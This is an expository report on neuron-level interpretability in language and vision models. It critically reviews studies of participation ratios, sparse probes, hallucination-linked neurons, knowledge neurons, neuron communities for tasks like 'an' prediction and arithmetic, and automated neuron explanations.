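The participation ratio avoids this dependence on coordinates. It measures how many directions the activations vary in, without requiring those directions to line up with neurons. Researchers first compute the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. The matrix's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions in which the activations are uncorrelated. The participation ratio is

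(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The activations vary in three directions, but unevenly, so the effective number of directions is 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero eigenvalue would give 1.

Rotating the activations turns their principal directions but does not change the variances along them, so the participation ratio is still 2. The number of active units, however, can change under rotation.

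The participation ratio changes if individual neurons are rescaled. Two uncorrelated neurons with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 2. Tripling one neuron's activations, and dividing its output weights by three to compensate, changes the variances to 9 and 1 and lowers the ratio to 100/82, or about 1.2. The nonlinearity allows this rescaling but rules out rotating the neurons, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

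A few extreme values can also dominate the result. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated residual-stream coordinates each have variance 0.25, so that the participation ratio is 4,096. If one token in every thousand has a value of 2,600 in one coordinate, that coordinate's variance rises to about 6,750 and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If these extreme values occur at the first token, researchers who include it could conclude that a layer has one effective dimension, while those who exclude it could find thousands. In either case, the ratio does not measure which directions affect the output.

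### How many neurons a probe needs

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so the smallest k that gives accurate predictions measures how concentrated the information is.

Finding the best k neurons requires a large search, since a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.8 billion possible groups of three. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) solved the problem exactly for small k. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They tested more than 100 properties in seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

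Some properties could be identified from a single neuron. One neuron fired almost exclusively on French text, and another on code in the programming language Go. Other properties could be identified only from a group of neurons. Each neuron that fired for the phrase "social security" also fired for many unrelated phrases, but adding up the activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

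A larger k does not necessarily mean that a property is in superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model might have separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, each with one clear meaning, and a probe for athletes would need all of them. In that case, k reflects how broad the researcher's category is. This also makes it hard to compare models. Larger models represented properties more sparsely on average, but a large model might also split a general "all capitals" neuron into separate ones for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

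The number also depends on the examples used to train and test the probe. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the detector's positives that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.) Yet titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations in the dataset, and most of the others occurred on section headings.

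A neuron's score on a balanced dataset does not establish what it usually responds to. A neuron that fires on 99% of title tokens and 1% of other tokens has an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set with 1,000 of each. But if only one token in a thousand belongs to a title in ordinary text, the neuron will fire on 990 title tokens and 9,990 other tokens in every million, so titles account for 9% of its activations.

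### Information that a network does not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the activations. For example, neurons A and B might both fire whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, but A's output raises the logit of "are" while B's has no effect on any later layer. A probe could predict plurality equally well from either neuron, even though ablating B wouldn't change the model's output. A researcher whose probe selected B would therefore not have found where the model uses the information.

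A neuron's activation can also predict an outcome because both have the same cause. Language models tend to have learned less about obscure people, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would help predict wrong answers. Setting its activation to zero would not supply the missing facts.

Sometimes a probe's accuracy reflects what the probe itself has learned. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hewitt and Liang showing that probes can be highly accurate on random control tasks. Gurnee and colleagues argue that probes that use only a few neurons are less prone to this, but still say probing gives limited insight into causation.

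Ablating the neurons that the probes found tests whether the model uses them. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text nearly unaffected, which is good evidence that the model uses the neuron. In the largest model, ablating a single French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A probe limited to one neuron (k = 1) can therefore find neurons whose effect on the loss differs greatly between models.

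Conversely, a probe can learn almost nothing from a massive activation, because the activation barely changes from one text to the next. Yet removing it can destroy the model's performance.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons could predict when it would hallucinate, meaning give a plausible but false answer. They called these neurons H-Neurons.

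To find them, the researchers asked each model general-knowledge questions and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and used GPT-4o to mark the words containing the actual answer. For every neuron, they divided the length of the vector it contributed by the length of the whole MLP output. In the two-neuron MLP from the beginning of this report, these ratios would be 1.18 and 0.28. They add up to more than 1 because the neurons' contributions partly cancel, so the ratio is not a neuron's share of the output. But it does take output weights into account, so rescaling a neuron doesn't change it.

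Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish false answers from correct answers and from the other words in each response. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushed most of the weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights were the H-Neurons. They made up 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand neurons, depending on the model. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the share was 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

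On new samples with equal numbers of true and false answers, classifiers using H-Neurons were correct about 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The random neurons still beat chance, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread widely through the network. The H-Neuron classifiers usually also worked on biomedical questions and questions about invented things. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% on invented things and random neurons scored 50.6%.

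The researchers also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's objections and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that H-Neurons encode a general tendency towards over-compliance. This intervention provides better evidence than prediction alone, especially since the researchers had not used the harmful instructions to select the neurons. But the effect was not always steady, and the researchers acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not an effective way to control hallucination.

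Cavus and colleagues repeated the analysis in September 2026 with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They labelled whole responses instead of individual words, and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. Nine neurons were enough to predict hallucination on general-knowledge questions with an AUROC of 0.811. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

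Intervention had much less effect. Setting the nine neurons to zero changed the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and a similar test in the medical model changed it by 0.9 points. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues regard them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should have raised accuracy, not lowered it. The result is hard to interpret because the group could also include neurons that predicted correct answers. The paper gives a random baseline of 0.482 for the general-knowledge test. If this is the accuracy after zeroing random neurons, more than half of the 2.4-point drop did not depend on which neurons were chosen.

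The number of selected neurons also depended partly on the L1 penalty. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron has a weight of 2 or each has a weight of 1, so the choice between these options is arbitrary. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it favours using both neurons. With ten near-copies of a neuron, an L1 probe might select one and an L2 probe all ten.

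This seems to have happened with the H-Neurons. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with a neuron the probe had left out. When they ranked neurons using an L2 penalty instead, at most a quarter of the original selection stayed near the top. Resampling the training data also changed which neurons the probe selected. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and two of the sets had none in common. Yet a probe trained on one of those two sets predicted hallucinations on the other with an AUROC of 0.809. Many different groups of neurons can therefore predict hallucinations, and a count of nine is the size of one such group, not the number of neurons that produce hallucinations.

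### Predicting how well a network generalises

Researchers have used statistics that describe a whole network to try to explain why it generalises, meaning that it performs well on data outside its training set. Many of these statistics measure feature learning, the extent to which training changes the network's internal representations. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that these measures capture how much the representations change but not whether the change is useful.

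One experiment compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels but cannot learn anything from them that generalises, so a statistic that explains generalisation should differ between the two groups. One statistic measures how far a network has moved from the linear approximation that describes it at the start of training. It did not distinguish correct from shuffled labels in a CIFAR-10 classifier. It did in a network trained on an artificial function, but changing the scale of that network's output removed the difference with little effect on its error.

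Another statistic is the number of directions in the last hidden layer needed to account for 95% of the network's output. It is more closely related to behaviour than the participation ratio is, because it weights directions by their contribution to the output rather than their variance. Göring and colleagues found that it could not distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on shuffled labels either. A network can produce its outputs from a few directions whether those outputs are right or wrong.

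Morcos and colleagues found a statistic that predicted generalisation. They ablated more and more units in random order, plotted the network's accuracy, and measured the area under the curve. A large area means that the network can lose many units before its accuracy falls. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 different settings, the rank correlation between this area and accuracy on new images was 0.914. When they used the area to choose among 48 settings, they picked the best one only 13% of the time, but their choice was on average within about one percentage point of the best accuracy. Networks trained on shuffled labels also lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on correct labels.

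These were small image classifiers, and the researchers cautioned that the method needed testing on more complicated datasets. Unlike measuring firing frequency or selectivity, the method also requires ablation.

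## How many neurons a behaviour depends on

To find out how many neurons a behaviour depends on, researchers have to change some neurons and check whether the behaviour persists. Published answers range from a couple of neurons to several thousand. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers removed, what they left in place and how much change in the behaviour they accepted.

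### Knowledge neurons

In an early and influential paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that the language model BERT expresses a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, through about four "knowledge neurons". BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks in sentences. The version they studied has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

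They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, estimating how much the probability of the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value.

Dai and colleagues used an average of about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. To filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they then kept only those that recurred in at least 70% of the phrasings. Finally, they moved the 70% cutoff up or down in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The published average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of this tuning.

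The identity of the neurons explained more than their number did. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen by activation alone lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The neurons were also fairly specific to individual facts. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

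Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from the output vectors of a fact's neurons and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. In another test, they erased the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often in facts about people's birthplaces. Perplexity more than doubled on those facts but rose by only 1% on other kinds of fact.

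### Why the edits did not show stored facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to the grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The method found one BERT neuron for the singular words and another for the plural words. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts. Because the method finds equally small groups of high-scoring neurons for a grammar rule, finding such a group is not evidence that it stores a fact.

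The plural neuron did not follow the rule exactly, either. Zeroing it made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected, but it did the same to "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but does not require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together.

The edits also rarely changed the model's decision. Across four sets of sentences, zeroing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word. A large relative change in probability can leave the decision unchanged. If the correct word has a probability of 0.60 and the incorrect word 0.10, a 29% cut lowers the correct word to 0.43, which is still far above 0.10. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and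 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

A stronger editing method, ROME, rewrites MLP weights instead of scaling a few activations. It changed the targeted answer at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but the change often didn't apply when the prompt was worded differently. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for people with toothache, it still recommended a dentist for people with "tooth pain".

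The failure to reverse decisions is the weaker objection, because the neurons could store a fact that other neurons also store. The failure to carry over is a stronger objection, although Niu and colleagues demonstrated it with ROME rather than with edits to knowledge neurons. Even if a model stores "Canada, then Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa, then Canada", so that changing one leaves the other alone, the edited weights would hold an association between words in one order, which is close to what Niu and colleagues say they hold.

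*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the search for knowledge neurons to a model that handles images as well as text. It found that an earlier method disturbed unrelated knowledge the least, but also suppressed the targeted knowledge less effectively. A method can have few side effects simply because the neurons it chooses have little effect at all.

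### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

Dai and Niu started from behaviours that people had picked out. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the neurons instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, and then investigated what each group does.

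They began by scoring every neuron at the last token of each prompt:

score = |h × slope of ln p with respect to h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This is the attribution estimate for zero ablation. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3, the score is 0.6, so zeroing the neuron should multiply or divide p by about 1.8. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt.

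Next, they built a graph connecting neurons that appear together in these lists more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of the ten million prompts. If their appearances were independent, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers required a z-score of at least 8, which is eight standard deviations above the expected number, or about 1,250 prompts in this example. They also required the two neurons to appear together on at least five prompts. Without that rule, two neurons that each appeared on only 100 prompts would be connected after appearing together once.

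The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into groups, which the paper calls communities. It looks for the division with the highest total of z-scores inside groups, minus γ for every pair of neurons in the same group. At γ = 64, a neuron should join a group of four only if its z-scores with those four add up to more than 256. At γ = 1,024, they must add up to more than 4,096, so a higher γ tends to produce smaller groups. The researchers ran the algorithm at six values of γ, from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top scorers on more than 20% of prompts.

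Finally, they tested each group on ten million new prompts. Let p be the model's normal distribution over next tokens, and let S be a set of layers that contain members of the group. The tests zero neurons only in those layers, and only at the last token:

- necessity = KL(p ‖ the distribution after zeroing the group's neurons in S)
- layer necessity = KL(p ‖ the distribution after zeroing all neurons in S except the always-on ones)
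- sufficiency = KL(p ‖ the distribution after zeroing all neurons in S except the group and the always-on ones)

A group passes on a prompt if its necessity and layer necessity are at least 0.7 and its sufficiency is at most 0.2. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value means that the group is sufficient. If the model was certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 0.50, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 0.82.

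Layer necessity prevents trivial successes. If the MLPs in S contribute nothing to a prediction, removing almost all of their neurons does no harm, so any group of neurons would seem sufficient.

Each group has several chances to pass, because the researchers listed the layers that contain its members and tried every unbroken run of entries on the list. A group in layers 2, 5 and 8 has six such runs, and a group in six layers has 21. These repeated attempts make the comparison with random groups especially important.

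### Six neurons for "an"

One group makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. Given "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, it is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

Shilov and colleagues focused on six of the group's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and sampled 8,000 prompts that end in "an". These six layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always on.

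| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Zero everything except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability normally averaged 0.57, so zeroing the six neurons usually destroyed the prediction. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The predictions that didn't depend on the original six were mostly completions of common expressions, such as "example" after "to give you an".

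Zeroing the six neurons did more damage than zeroing nearly all of the neurons in their layers. This may be because the other neurons promote words that would fit the sentence if not for the "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

All of these tests use zero ablation, so the six neurons might only supply a general-purpose constant, like the ones Yavuz found. The best evidence against that explanation is the group's specificity. It passed all three tests on 20,339 of the new prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an".

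The six neurons, with help from the four always-on neurons, are sufficient to replace the MLPs of six layers at one position, but they could not produce "essential" by themselves. The other 26 layers, with more than 370,000 neurons, kept working throughout, as did all the attention heads and all computation at earlier tokens.

### One, two, six or ten?

To see how the six neurons' contributions combine, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and zeroed every other neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones. They then tested all 64 subsets of the group. The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none.

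The neuron in layer 14 was the strongest. Keeping only that neuron lowered the divergence to 0.68, which recovers 86% of the group's effect. Adding the neuron in layer 5 lowered the divergence to 0.07, almost as good as the full group. Yet removing any one of the six neurons from the full group, including the one in layer 14, hardly changed the divergence, which stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20.

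Applying the paper's own thresholds to these averages gives a different count for each question:

| Question | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| How many disrupt the prediction when removed alone? | 0 |
| How few are enough to preserve it? | 2 |
| How few must one remove to disrupt it? | 3 |
| How many did the algorithm group together in these layers? | 6 |
| How many did the sufficiency test keep? | 10 |

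One neuron is enough only if 86% of the effect is acceptable, because a divergence of 0.68 fails the sufficiency test. Two neurons pass, but it would be misleading to say that the behaviour depends on two, because at least one other pair comes close to passing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 reach a divergence of about 0.2 without the layer-14 neuron.

Ten is too many. The always-on neurons are influential on a large share of all prompts, so they are not specific to "an".

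Six is the best count of the neurons that take part, though they contribute unequally. Pairing the layer-14 neuron with each of four others in the group brought the divergence below 0.5. Pairing it with the fifth did not, so that neuron may add little. Shilov and colleagues use the term "redundant voting" for this arrangement, in which neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other.

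Groups of about the same size can differ in whether they still work after losing one neuron. Another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, has seven neurons in four layers, so it is about the same size as the group for "an". In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicted "Delta" as the next word with near certainty, but without the group it predicted "location". Removing just one of the seven neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

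### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single group has to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% if it has to pass in at least twelve. Most of these groups are small. When groups are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the figure for at least one layer is still 6.7%.

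Some of this coverage would arise by chance. In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size, its layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. This baseline is much more demanding than random neurons, because the shuffled groups contain neurons that already matter somewhere. Still, the result is a reason for some caution about the 10.3%, since groups with no real connection between their members reached nearly a third of the real groups' coverage.

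In the same run, the researchers also ranked neurons by activation alone, without the gradient. The resulting groups covered 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups did. Strong joint activation is therefore a poor guide to which neurons produce a prediction together.

Even on the covered prompts, the groups explain only part of the prediction. A prompt counts as covered if a group accounts for what the MLP in one of the 32 layers contributes at the last token. For example, after "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", a group of nine neurons selects "are" over "is", but it does not explain how the model determined that a verb should come next or what the attention heads did.

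More than 10.3% of the model's behaviour may depend on small groups, because the method can miss a group that rarely appears in the data or whose neurons the attribution score underestimates. At each value of γ, it puts each neuron in only one group, even though a neuron might work with several. It also ignores neuron activity before the last token, so on "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 at its own position. Searching at more values of γ would not help much, since 14 values covered 10.37% of prompts and the chosen six covered 10.28%.

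The number of groups with a given function is also a poor guide to how often the model uses them. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, sort 5,281 groups by function. Groups for grammar were 2.9% of the total but covered 15.3% of the prompts that at least one sorted group covered. Groups for common phrases were 42.3% of the total and covered 31.3% of those prompts. The researchers warn that some of the labels may be wrong or too broad.

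### Arithmetic

Studies have put the number of neurons needed for addition at 3,200, 28 and eight. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues obtained the largest number in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different problem to see how much the answer changed. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, about 1.4% of each layer, and set the others to their mean activations. The model could still do the arithmetic. This gives 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

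Many of these neurons followed simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. For example, one neuron was active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and several such neurons together raised the logit of 158 above those of other answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. When the researchers zeroed all the neurons for a rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

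Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model fails when too few neurons contribute, as might be expected if it answers by adding up many small contributions. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average, so the count did not predict errors in the expected way. The total that the neurons added to the correct answer's logit predicted errors a little better, since it was slightly higher for right answers. The count and the total can differ in this way because neurons contribute different amounts. For example, five neurons that add 0.2 each contribute 1.0, which is less than the 1.5 from three neurons that add 0.5 each.

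In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the 28 neurons, all in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, while studying how the model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February".

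To choose the neurons, they trained a procedure to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum. They then calculated what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies along those directions. If the first coordinate alone carried the sum, a neuron with output vector (3, 4) would score 3/5, or 0.6. Most neurons scored low, and the researchers set the cutoff at 0.4 by eye. This left 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons in the three smaller sets were also among the 28, except for one of the hours neurons.

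Zeroing the 28 neurons caused large drops in accuracy on all four tasks, while keeping only those 28 in layer 18 preserved most of it:

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

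This is good evidence that the neurons transfer across tasks, because the researchers chose the 28 using addition alone. The way the neurons are organised also explains why the counts differ. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at a regular interval, or period, of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with different periods work together to identify the sum, much as you can tell that a number is 14 if you know it ends in 4 and lies between 10 and 20. Questions about months and weekdays involve small sums, so the model can answer them without the neurons with the longest periods, which are the ones missing from those sets.

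Knowing the neurons' periods allows more precise predictions than knowing that there are 28 of them. Two of the neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. If the model uses them for this, removing them should make it confuse neighbouring numbers. Zeroing just these two did shift probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons, most of the new errors in addition came from problems with two large numbers. They infer that the cutoff of 0.4 probably excluded some neurons with long periods, which would make 28 an undercount.

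Shilov and colleagues' method found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19. They also checked their attribution score against the 28 neurons. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 on ordinary addition, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays. The two methods therefore identify many of the same neurons but would not give the same count.

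The three totals do not contradict each other, because the studies removed different amounts of the model. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from 16 layers at once and needed to keep 200 in each. Feucht and colleagues removed neurons from one layer and left the other 31 intact. On the prompts where it passed, the group of eight had to replace the MLPs of at most two layers. The studies also used different versions of Llama and different problems. None of the totals can show whether the model adds using a single general mechanism, as Feucht and colleagues describe, or a collection of separate rules, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, because that depends on how the neurons work together.

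The count of 28 neurons also does not predict when the model will be wrong, because it stays the same while accuracy varies with a question's wording. The model answered 81% of questions about months correctly in the standard wording, but only 19% when the question was about when a pregnant woman would give birth. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on the birth questions from 19% to 13%, so they still contributed. But keeping only those 28 in layer 18 raised it to 27%, which suggests that other neurons in the layer were reducing accuracy.

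Many of the model's errors arise after it has finished the addition. It tends to get questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the residual stream that carries the sum in such questions and copied it into ordinary addition problems. In 63% of the tests that used wrongly answered questions, the model then produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, which here is June.

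## How many meanings a neuron has

Two estimates of how many neurons in GPT-2 XL a person can understand differ by a factor of about 40. In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata counted 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons as interpretable. By October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The model's weights had not changed since 2023, so the difference comes from how he measured the neurons.

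### Scoring an explanation

The 1.7% comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain each neuron of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text on which the neuron fires strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
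2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some new excerpts, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimated activations and the real ones. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

A neuron counted towards the 1.7% if its score was above 0.7, which means the explanation accounted for about half of the variance in its activations. The new excerpts mixed random text with text on which the neuron fired strongly. When the researchers scored the explanations on random text alone, only about 0.2% of neurons passed.

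A correct explanation can fail this test. Suppose a neuron responds to chess, and four of ten test tokens are about chess. The neuron's activations are 10, 2, 2 and 2 on those four and 0 on the other six. GPT-4 is given only the explanation that the neuron responds to chess, so it estimates 5 for each chess token and 0 for the rest. It correctly identifies every token that activates the neuron, but the correlation between its estimates and the activations is only 0.67, so the neuron would not count as interpretable.

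High scores can also be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-2 XL explanations two stricter tests. The first was whether a neuron fires on all the inputs that match its explanation and only on those. For example, the explanation "colours" is too broad if the neuron doesn't fire on "green", and too narrow if it also fires on "Tuesday". The second was whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations that had seemed most reliable had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

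Automated explanations have improved since then. In 2024, another group published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the group's own measure of quality, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. The human average suggests that a cutoff of 0.7 is demanding, although the two groups scored descriptions with different models.

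Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that explain a neuron in a single pass struggle when the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. On this view, a low score for an explanation can mean that the neuron has two clear meanings and the explanation covers only one.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated things. He now works at Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools and was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The company has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand neural networks by studying their neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed.

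Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it famous in a 2020 paper, and now thinks it detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it.

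These extra cases are better evidence than the two original ones. Almost any two things have something in common, so it is easy to find a description that covers both cats and cars. But a V-shape detector should also respond to things that are neither, such as bullet trains, and nobody would predict that response from "cats and cars".

But for the description to pass the other half of Huang and colleagues' test, V shapes in general should activate the neuron. Broad descriptions tend to do badly on this half. "Physical objects" would cover everything on the list above, but also the snail. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. Researchers could test how much the V shape explains by comparing the neuron's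 response to a cat with its response to other equally pointed objects. If the neuron responds much more strongly to the cat, it detects something about cats as well.

Cammarata found more than a hundred other neurons in Inception v1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When he is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without groups of nouns. He also found a neuron in a recent language model that fired mostly on "pr", but sometimes on Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses also contained "pr" words, so the neuron had looked mixed only because he could not read some of its inputs.

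For this reason, he says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer rather than the neuron. He is right about the "pr" neuron, but his position is hard to refute, because any neuron that seems mixed might have a common theme that nobody has noticed yet. The claim becomes testable when someone predicts what else a neuron will respond to.

### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons have meanings that no single description covers well. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

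If a neuron has several meanings because of recursive generalisation, those meanings should be closely related, whereas superposition would make them unrelated, so knowing one would tell you almost nothing about the others.

However, "nearby" is a loose standard, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two ideas. Cats, for example, can be linked to jaguars, then to Jaguar the car maker, and then to cars. The "diy" example is convincing because each meaning appeared in turn as the network trained. Without a record of that order, someone could invent a plausible history for any mixture of meanings.

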